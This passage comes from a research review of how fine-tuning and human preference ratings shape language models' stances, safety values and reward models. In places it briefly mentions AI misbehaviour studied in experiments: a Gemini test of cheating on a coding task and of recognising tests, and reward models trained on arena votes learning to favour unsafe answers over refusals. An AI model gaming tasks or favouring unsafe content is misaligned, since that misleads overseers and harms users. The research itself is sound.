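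*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this explanation by training with 32-bit numbers instead. The models performed identically but no longer had the unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also criticises Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed amount, because the smallest possible change in bfloat16 depends on the size of the weight. With a test that allows for this, Zhu and colleagues found between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning with checked answers. Raising the learning rate, which makes each step larger, removed most of the effect.

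Zhu and colleagues think rounding only partly explains which weights appear to change. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, using different data and methods. In a typical layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two models changed in both, compared with roughly 44% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights visibly change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues. A figure such as "20% of parameters" thus reflects the number format, the learning rate and the length of training, and gives little information about the ratings.

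The size of the weight changes is also a poor guide to their effects. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In a small image-recognition network, KL(starting ‖ trained) on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, KL accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 in its own language models, or about 27% of the variation if the relationship is linear. KL looks like the better guide, but these results don't settle how reliable it is for language models.

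### Tuning Contribution

Two models can produce the same output through different internal calculations. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proposes Tuning Contribution (TuCo), a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to those calculations on a particular prompt. It runs from 0 to 1 and requires the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models.

Language models of the usual kind turn each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an output and adds it to the hidden state. TuCo splits that output in two:

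1. Give the same hidden state to a layer of the base model and to the matching layer of the fine-tuned model.
2. Record the base layer's output as the pre-training component. Subtract it from the fine-tuned layer's output to get the fine-tuning component.
3. Add both components to the hidden state, which gives exactly the state that the fine-tuned model would have reached, and move to the next layer.
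4. After the last layer, add up each component over all the layers, for the last token of the prompt only.
5. Divide the size of the fine-tuning total by the combined size of the two totals. The size of a list is the sum of its numbers, ignoring minus signs.

Both layers receive the same hidden state because, if each model ran separately, a difference in an early layer would carry over into all the later ones and could make an unchanged layer look different.

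A small example is a model with two layers and hidden states of two numbers. In the first layer, the base model outputs (3, 1) and the fine-tuned model outputs (3, 2), so the fine-tuning component is (0, 1). In the second, the base model outputs (1, 2) and the fine-tuned model outputs (2, 2), so the component is (1, 0). The base model's outputs add up to (4, 3) and the fine-tuning components to (1, 1). Measured by the sum of absolute values, these totals have sizes 7 and 2, so TuCo is 2/(7 + 2), or about 0.22. If the second component had been (0, −1) instead, the fine-tuning total and TuCo would both be zero, even though fine-tuning had changed the output of both layers.

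Nuti and colleagues made the fine-tuning component stronger or weaker while the model ran, to check that it affects behaviour. Strengthening it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best strength for each subject of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, improved average accuracy by 1.0% to 2.7%, depending on the model.

TuCo also varied with the prompt, as expected. Nuti and colleagues compared conversations from HH-RLHF with excerpts from web pages, which resemble the text that base models learn from. For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. TuCo is also generally lower on inputs where a model's safeguards fail.

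Comparing final outputs can suggest that fine-tuning is contributing less when it is contributing more. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contained examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the two models' final hidden states shrank at first, while TuCo, which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to the calculation, rose.

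TuCo measures the combined effect of all the training that separates the two models. For Llama 2's chat models, that training includes both SFT and RLHF, so a high score is not evidence that human ratings had a large effect. Using the SFT model instead of the base model in the calculation would isolate the effect of preference training, but not the effect of the raters' choices within it.

### From a small distance to a small influence

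A trained model's closeness to its starting point doesn't prove that ratings mattered little, though people sometimes argue that it does. The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the reported distance is small in the ways that matter, that models so close together behave alike, and that ratings which barely change behaviour have little influence.

A reported distance is an average, so it can be small even when the model's behavior on some prompts has completely reversed. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks for something dangerous, and training raises the chance of a refusal on those prompts from 1% to 99% but changes nothing else. The distance is 4.5 nats on those prompts but only 0.045 nats averaged over all prompts, or 0.00045 nats per token if answers are 100 tokens long. The whole change may be in the first token. If both models follow "Sorry" with a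 refusal and "Sure" with instructions, training only has to change which word the model usually starts with.

Models that are close enough behave alike. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any behaviour on a given prompt can change by at most the square root of KL/2. At 0.02 nats, no behaviour can become more than 10 percentage points more or less common. At 0.33 nats the limit is 41 points, and the shift from 50% to 88% in the worked case is 38 points. At 2 nats or more, the inequality allows any change. The argument is therefore sound for very small distances, provided that they are measured over whole answers and on the prompts that matter.

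A small change in behaviour may also come from a high β rather than from weak ratings. At β = 5 in the worked case, the probability of the preferred answer would rise from 50% to only 55%. Some small changes are still important. Cutting the share of dangerous advice from 7% to 1%, for example, moves a model by only 0.04 nats on the prompts concerned.

A large distance may also be mostly a change in style. If training makes a model open 98% of its answers with "Great question!" instead of 2%, the model moves 3.7 nats, nearly as far as in the refusal example, even if the rest of each answer stays the same. But readers can't safely judge from the text alone whether a change is only stylistic. In the Qwen team's experiments, many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but the swaps decided whether the model solved the problem.

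Measuring a model's distance from its starting point can't replace comparing it directly with a control model. Suppose training on real ratings moves a model 5 nats and training on shuffled labels moves it 4. The real labels did not necessarily contribute 1 nat, because the two models may have moved in different directions.

The log ratios behind the KL divergence do preserve the direction of the change. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) subtract a base model's log-probabilities from those of its fine-tuned version to get a "behavior delta". They then add the delta from a small pair of models to a large base model. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model splits its probability between places and a year, and fine-tuning shifts it towards places. The large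 base model gives high probability to the right city, but also to the year. Adding the small models' delta produces the right city.

Mitchell and colleagues also used DPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and another on the harmlessness pairs. Mixing the two deltas in different proportions let them trade helpfulness against harmlessness without further training.

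### How easily later training undoes the change

Even a large change can be undone, because nothing in the objective preserves the effect of earlier ratings. If later ratings favour the opposite answer by the same margin, the formula for the optimum predicts an exact reversal. With β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1 in the other direction, the odds of the originally preferred answer shrink by the same factor of 7.4, and its probability falls from 88% back to 50%.

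There is less direct evidence on how long these changes last. Nuti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, which examined the inner workings of models fine-tuned on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning had mostly formed "wrappers" around abilities from the original training. These wrappers usually occupied a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning removed them easily. Behaviour that people have rated across thousands of varied prompts may be harder to remove than a wrapper for one artificial task.

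Later training can also erode a behaviour without being meant to. Results from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the risk grows with the KL divergence that the new training causes, measured on the new task. They tested old abilities in general knowledge, programming and following instructions, so their results don't show whether a trait such as politeness fades in the same way.

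## Which training stage set the behaviour

An assistant goes through several stages of training, and any of them could have produced a behaviour that people attribute to ratings. To find out which did, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during and after each stage. They ask every checkpoint the same questions and attribute any change in the answers between one checkpoint and the next to the training in between. In the invented politeness example, this method attributes 40 points to SFT and 20 to preference training.

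*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the four published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. On a recall test, the base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final model, after reinforcement learning with checked rewards, 48. Nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from SFT. But the paper cautions that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one training method, and the first stage has the most to correct. After SFT, only 58 failures remained for DPO to fix. OpenAI's 2019 summarisation study had the same problem, since training on ratings improved accuracy far more in plain GPT-2 than in a GPT-2 that had already had SFT.

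Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared. To learn what a stage contributes under other conditions, researchers have to change its data, run it at a different point in training, or leave it out.

### Stances on political topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on political and moral topics through SFT and preference training. From prompts that people in 75 countries wrote, they chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the average over a topic's questions gave the model's stance. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of judge.

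Two measures summarise the changes:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the later checkpoint − its probability at the earlier one

drift time = steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level / all steps in the stage

If support for immigration rises from 30% to 50%, the drift magnitude is 0.20. If it comes within the 95% confidence interval of its peak after 300 of 1,000 training steps, the drift time is 0.3.

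In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the effect of SFT depended heavily on whose answers the model imitated. They took base models of two sizes from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. They saved a checkpoint every 500 of roughly 6,000 steps, so 0.09 is about the earliest drift time they could have recorded, and the shift may have been faster. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15.

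The SFT models then had preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with three methods: DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm in the RLHF runs) and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the starting model from the formula and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". For three topics, the changes in the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers were:

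| Topic | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The last three columns are for UltraFeedback and appear to describe the same model as the first. "Minimal" fits the results for abortion but not for climate change, where SimPO reversed almost all of the shift that SFT had caused. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Every entry for preference training is negative, so all three methods moved the model back away from neutrality on these topics.

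### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the datasets. They call the difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers the value gap, and they found it was small in commonly used datasets, where paired answers often differ only in style or tone. If both answers support immigration, making one more probable and the other less probable doesn't push the model toward a different stance.

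To test this, they built pairs with a wide gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was the chosen one, and in the other the labels were reversed. Since both versions contain the same texts, any systematic difference between the resulting models must come from the labels. For Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat, the changes on immigration were:

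| Method | Change in support when labels favour support | Change in opposition when labels favour opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

DPO moved the stance by about half the scale in whichever direction the labels pointed. (The main text of the paper describes the 0.46 as a change in support, but the full results show that it belongs to opposition.)

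Bhatia and colleagues infer that DPO strongly amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and moves the model only partway towards others. The immigration figures fit this, but the pattern is weak overall. Averaged over all 11 topics, DPO raised support by 0.42 in one version and opposition by 0.49 in the other.

The finding that PPO barely moves stances is also less general than it looks. It holds for the Llama model trained on WildChat, where no stance that the labels favoured rose by more than 0.14. For models trained on Alpaca, the reported increases under PPO were 0.37 for opposition to immigration and 0.54 for opposition to progressive economic policies. However, the tables for Llama and Qwen list identical drift magnitudes for every topic and method, so at least one of them must be wrong. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's, which could explain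 part of DPO's larger effect, although learning rates aren't strictly comparable between methods.

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point, and that runs with different values of β confirm this, but their paper's formulas imply the opposite. In the DPO formula, the same implied reward gap requires a larger change in the odds when β is smaller, so a smaller β allows more drift, as they correctly state for PPO. A smaller β also shrinks the DPO gradient, so the model could move less in an unfinished run, but only because it was training more slowly.

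### Replacing a stance and adjusting it

SFT and DPO also respond differently to a stance that a model already has. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on different mixtures, from 0% to 100% Democratic answers in steps of 10. An agreement score counts how often a model's answers match each party's majority:

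agreement = matches with Democrats / (matches with Democrats + matches with Republicans)

The 11 copies scored between 0.00 and 0.99. Liu and colleagues then trained every copy again on each of the mixtures. With a second round of SFT, every copy reached 0.5 on a mixture between 40% and 60%, whatever its earlier score. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the copies close to their earlier scores, and bringing an extreme copy back to 0.5 required a clear majority of answers from the other party.

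The two loss functions explain much of this. The SFT loss is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as the data do, so balanced data pull any model towards 50%. For DPO, suppose that a share p of the labels prefers answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

When ratings are evenly split (p = 50%), the factor is 1, so the model keeps whatever stance it had, even a one-sided one. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises its probability from 1% to 37%. A 70% majority raises it from 1% to 98%. A moderate majority can therefore overturn a one-sided stance if training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

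The first stage can also leave effects that comparing checkpoints by agreement scores alone would not reveal. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the answer of the party they agreed with less. In two-stage models that were neutral after both stages, this instruction flipped 58% of the answers that had matched the favoured party. It flipped only 5% to 7% in models that were partisan after the first stage and neutral after the second.

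### Gemini without its later stages

A team at Google DeepMind tested the effect of the training stages after SFT by comparing models with and without them. The team took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after their initial training on text and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also had reinforcement learning and other later training.

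The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- decisions in ethical dilemmas, and signs that the model had recognised a test
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to make an algorithm run faster
- problem behaviours in answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers

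The SFT-only and released models were "remarkably similar" throughout. The team did not expect to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from the initial training and SFT combined, but concluded that they do. They warn against applying the result to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. For the prompts from AI Studio users, an AI judge checked the models' reasoning and answers, and many of the problems it flagged were probably false alarms.

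This design gives stronger evidence about later training than a comparison of published checkpoints, because the released model and the SFT-only model share everything up to the point where they diverge. It still can't isolate the effect of human ratings, because the omitted stages include other kinds of reinforcement learning, and two stages with opposite effects could cancel out. The tests also concern safety, so the later stages may have changed tone, length or usefulness without affecting the results. Google DeepMind doesn't report who or what wrote the SFT answers.

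### Safety values in Olmo 3

Preference training reversed part of the effect of SFT in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model with public training data. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO, the preference training stage.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of this work, describes the test, which has 43,960 requests that each set two of 265 values against each other. An AI judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly the model's answer favoured each value. The value with the higher score won, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the wins and losses into a ranking. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose after SFT, which included data written to teach safe behaviour. They fell after DPO, while values such as "luxury" rose. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little, perhaps because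 its rewards came only from automatic checks. Since the ranking is relative, a value can also fall because others have risen.

Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often. For some values, the top-scoring answers were nearly always refusals, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of those values.

They also predicted the changes from the DPO dataset without training a model on it. They ran the SFT model on both answers in each pair and subtracted its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. The average difference shows which way the dataset pushes the model. They then used example answers to find a direction for each value in the same space, and took a dot product to measure how well that direction agreed with the average difference. If the average difference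 is (2, −1), a value with the direction (1, 0) scores 2 and one with the direction (0, 1) scores −1, so training should strengthen the first value relative to the second.

The ranking of these scores had a correlation of 0.741 with the ranking of the actual changes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A random 1% of the data gave similar predictions, which suggests the push towards less refusal came from across the dataset, not from a few pairs. But Sun and colleagues think their method is probably just detecting the change in refusals. The longer account, which covers more models and datasets, calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

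Experiments in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* show why the direction of the labels isn't always enough to predict the outcome. Training on 16,000 of the DPO pairs changed Olmo's values only slightly. Reversing the labels on the same pairs made the model safer and changed its values more, because the reversed labels reinforced what SFT had taught. Training on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, in which the chosen answer is the safer of the two, made Olmo less safe, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than its own.

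The results for Tülu 3 are less consistent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that these models had learned from their SFT data as training continued with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some quirks grew stronger and others weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

### Starting model, dataset and algorithm

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, compared the preference data with the choice of starting model and training algorithm. They trained all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO).

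The test was about politeness. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The model has to pick the speaker's most likely reply from eight options, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted the choices to a formula that cognitive scientists had developed for people:

value of a reply = a × information + b × kindness + c × self-presentation

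Information is how well the listener can work out the true rating from the reply, and kindness is how good a rating the reply suggests. Self-presentation is how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights a, b and c that best reproduce a model's choices describe how it trades these off.

Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama with either dataset and either algorithm. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and a lower weight on kindness than training on HH-RLHF. The choice between DPO and PPO made little difference to most results. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training, and neither dataset made the two models converge. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its original training data may have had an outsized effect compared with the preference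 dataset or the algorithm.

That ranking is based on reading training curves, not on a calculation of how much of the variation each factor explains. Three features of the design could also make the ratings look weaker than they are. Both starting models were assistants whose developers had already used preference training on them, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama may partly reflect earlier preference data. All eight models also had SFT on the chosen answers from their dataset before the measurements began, so the labels had already affected which texts the models imitated. Every PPO run used the same reward model, itself trained on parts of both datasets, so switching datasets changed the texts but not the source of the reward.

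### Ratings passed on through SFT answers

The evidence that SFT sets a model's values is good for many of the stances in *Value Drifts* and for the safety tests on Gemini, but weaker for Olmo, whose safety values fell again during DPO. Even where SFT does set the values, this doesn't show that human ratings matter little, because the answers used in SFT may come from a model that ratings have already changed.

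WildChat is such a case, because its answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the shift towards neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the model behind those conversations, which tended to refuse or stay neutral. Some of the 0.38 shift on immigration may therefore come from ratings that OpenAI's raters gave years earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because GPT-3.5 had also been through SFT, which could have made it neutral instead.

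A checkpoint comparison can miss the effect of ratings that reach a model through its SFT data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a teacher model gives neutral answers 40% of the time before training on ratings and 80% afterwards. A developer uses answers from the teacher trained on ratings for SFT on a new base model, which goes from 20% neutral to 80%. Preference training then changes nothing. In a checkpoint comparison, all 60 points appear to come from SFT and none from ratings. But if the developer had used answers from the teacher before it was trained on ratings, the new model would have reached only 40%, so 40 of the 60 points depend on the teacher's ratings.

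Liu and colleagues showed that a model can pass on its preferences in this way even when the training examples never mention them. They chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers that leaned towards opposite groups on questions of party, education or religion. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, which covered common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then used SFT to train smaller models on those answers. None of the questions were about opinions.

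Liu and colleagues grouped the results by teacher training, topic, test and student model. In every group, students of the teachers that leaned towards the first side agreed with that side more than the other students did. This held even for the mathematics problems, where the teachers wrote out full answers instead of choosing an option. The effect was smallest for teachers that had SFT and then DPO. The teachers had learned their leanings from survey answers rather than from raters' comparisons of texts, so the experiment shows that leanings can pass from teacher to student but doesn't measure how much human influence passes this way. To measure that, a developer could repeat the invented example with a real teacher, using its answers from before and after preference training.

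The small shifts during preference training are also weak evidence about human raters. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so the results in the first table show the effect of an AI judge's choices. HH-RLHF contains human choices, and Bhatia and colleagues found similarly stable stances after training on it, but its pairs, too, offered little contrast in stance. A rater who sees two neutral answers about abortion can choose the clearer or kinder one but cannot ask for one that takes a side.

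## Which traits the ratings reward

Ratings can favour a trait only if the answers differ on it. In a dataset with a small value gap, for example, the ratings express almost no preference between political stances, whatever the raters believe. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls a trait a measurable preference of a dataset if one answer in a pair often has more of it than the other, and an expressed preference if it predicts which answer raters chose.

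Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, with these invented figures:

| Trait | Pairs that differ on it | Raters chose the answer with more of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulleted lists | 400 | 260 times (65%) |
| Jokes | 300 | 150 times (50%) |
| Cited sources | 0 | |

Lists and jokes are both measurable in these pairs, but the raters expressed a preference only for lists. They may also care a great deal about sources, but these pairs gave them no way to show it. The terms "measurable" and "expressed preference" describe the ratings rather than the trained model, which might use lists a little more often, use them everywhere, or learn some other trait that usually came with them.

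Which preferences a dataset can measure depends only on its prompts and answers, so a developer can check this before paying raters. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and they differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. PRISM's raters therefore had little chance to express a preference on many of the traits that Community Alignment measures.

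### Finding traits without a list of guesses

Researchers used to pick a trait, such as length or flattery, and test whether raters favoured it. This approach misses any trait that nobody thought to test. Movva and colleagues instead extract the traits from the answers.

The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. If answer A has the embedding (5, 1) and answer B has (2, 3), the difference is (3, −2). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a person can't tell what any one of them means.

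A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes the differences readable by learning a dictionary of patterns and rewriting each difference as a weighted sum of only a few of them. In the small example, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), which turns out to correspond to bulleted lists, and (0, 1), which corresponds to hedging. The difference is then 3 units of lists minus 2 units of hedging, so A has more lists and hedges less. Movva and colleagues used 32 patterns per dataset, with an average of four active in any pair. Larger dictionaries mostly produced duplicates.

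The patterns start without names, so Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs in which a pattern was strong and had it describe how the answers differed. A smaller model then used only that description to mark which answer showed the trait more in each of up to 300 other pairs. If its marks didn't correlate significantly with the pattern's weights, the researchers dropped the pattern.

Up to this point the method has not used the labels. The last step fits a logistic regression for each trait:

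P(A chosen) = logistic(α + b × trait difference + c × length difference)

The model includes a length term because raters in many datasets prefer longer answers. Without it, the estimate for a trait that comes with extra words would include the effect of length. Movva and colleagues rescale the trait difference so that one unit is one standard deviation. If b is 0.5, a one-unit difference multiplies A's odds of winning by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which would raise an even chance to 62%. They report the result as the average change in the chance of winning when an answer has more of the trait than the other answer.

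Movva and colleagues tested how well the named traits predict the preference labels, using AUC. This is the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair in which A won above a random pair in which B won, so guessing gives 0.5. Across seven datasets, the traits averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text of the same pairs averaged 0.766. The traits therefore account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is right. Their results therefore don't show how much raters reward correctness.

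Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active traits, compared with 33.3% for four inactive traits picked at random. Because a third of the explanations matched even inactive traits, the judge must have accepted loose matches.

### Seven datasets, conflicting preferences

Direct answers and structured formatting did well in most of the datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The figures here are changes in the chance of winning, with length held constant:

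| Dataset | Trait | Change in points | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 23% |
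| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing affected votes more than any other trait. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that one answer typically refused a toxic request, as it should, while the other often supplied unsafe content and won. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred the refusals. Many developers pool the two datasets and so train on labels that partly cancel out.

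Movva and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns the preference against refusals. They trained one on the LMArena labels and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would pick the best answer 25% of the time. The model picked it 8.9% of the time, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal trait was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other subjects.

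This is the paper's headline "37%" safety gain. It is a gain in percentage points for a reward model, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the result. But both runs used the same texts, so the labels must have caused the difference. The repair also replaced the raters' choices with what the researchers thought the raters should have chosen.

### From choosing a trait to wanting it

An expressed preference for a trait is a correlation between that trait and raters' choices, and raters may not want the trait at all. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs has a bulleted list, and in 80 of those pairs that answer is also the more accurate one. Raters who care only about accuracy will choose the answer with the list 80% of the time. An analyst who has recorded accuracy can look at the other 20 pairs and see that the answer with the list lost every time. If the answer with the list had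 been more accurate in all 100 pairs, neither an analysis of the labels nor a reward model trained on them could separate the two traits.

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects a dislike of irrelevant material rather than hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. HH-RLHF's penalty for uncertainty carries a similar risk, since workers who disliked evasive answers may have taught models to sound sure of everything.

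One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two experiments in which about 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in a moral dilemma or between films. After each choice, some participants saw the reasons that a program had inferred, such as a liking for suspense, and could correct them. For the dilemmas, corrections improved predictions of the same person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points when people could only confirm or delete a reason, and by 2.3 points when they could adjust its strength. For films, adjusting the strength improved predictions by 2.6 points, but confirming or deleting reasons didn't improve them. Film participants preferred the corrected profile of their tastes in both versions. People's accounts of their own reasons therefore contain useful information, but an account can feel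 right to someone without helping to predict their choices.

Asking an AI for the reasons behind votes is easier, but its answers are harder to verify. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o explain 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 categories covered over 89% of them. Clarity came up in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. When 50 other people saw the same answers and votes, they accepted GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they were judging only whether the reason was plausible, and the original voters weren't asked. Dislike of refusals, the strongest effect that Movva and colleagues found in votes from this site, isn't among the seven most common categories. It may have been counted under another category, or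 the two samples may differ. Explaining votes one at a time can also miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of them.

### What a reward model learns to score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines how preference labels affect a reward model's scores. It compares two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open project. The earlier one was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. Both scored the answers in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, so the differences between their scores show roughly what adding HH-RLHF changed.

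GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 traits. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were traits that a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

reward = constant for the prompt + sum of the weights of the traits present

Both answers in a pair share the constant, so the weights come from differences between answers to the same prompt. If two answers differ only in harmlessness and score 1.5 and −0.6, the weight on harmlessness is 2.1.

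The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry curve, a harmless answer's chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one rose from 30% to 89%. The reward model therefore did come to favor harmlessness, as HH-RLHF intended. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised an answer's score, but by less.

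Agreement with the raters rose less than the change in weights might suggest, from 57% of pairs to 74%. The later model still gave the higher score to the rejected answer in 26% of the pairs, including some that the earlier model had ordered correctly:

| Reward models' agreement with the raters | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agreed | 48% | 86% |
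| Only the later one agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Neither agreed | 18% | 34% |
| Only the earlier one agreed | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so the last column can cover only the remainder.

### Model failure or label noise

The 26% may be the reward model's mistakes or label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the raters would choose on careful, repeated judgement. The table gives some support to noise, because where neither reward model agreed with the raters, GPT-4 Turbo usually didn't either. Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the answers apart. They found disagreement more common where the rejected answer had good traits or the chosen one had bad traits.

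It isn't surprising for a good reward model to contradict 26% of the labels. When the Bradley-Terry scores of two responses differ by 1, even a reward model that matched the raters' exact probabilities would contradict 27 labels in 100.

There is also evidence of failure. Revel and colleagues had another model reword about 1% of the pairs, changing the tone while keeping the meaning, and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks stayed the same. Agreement with the raters dropped to 71%. Noisy labels can't explain that drop, because the labels were the same before and after. GPT-4 Turbo is an imperfect judge, since it and the reward model both began as language models trained on large collections of text and may share errors. Revel and colleagues also warn of circularity.

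The most likely explanation is that many of the 26% are close calls or mislabelled pairs and some are real mistakes, but the proportions are unknown. Only new ratings of the same pairs, preferably several per pair, could distinguish them.

### Weak answers can still teach

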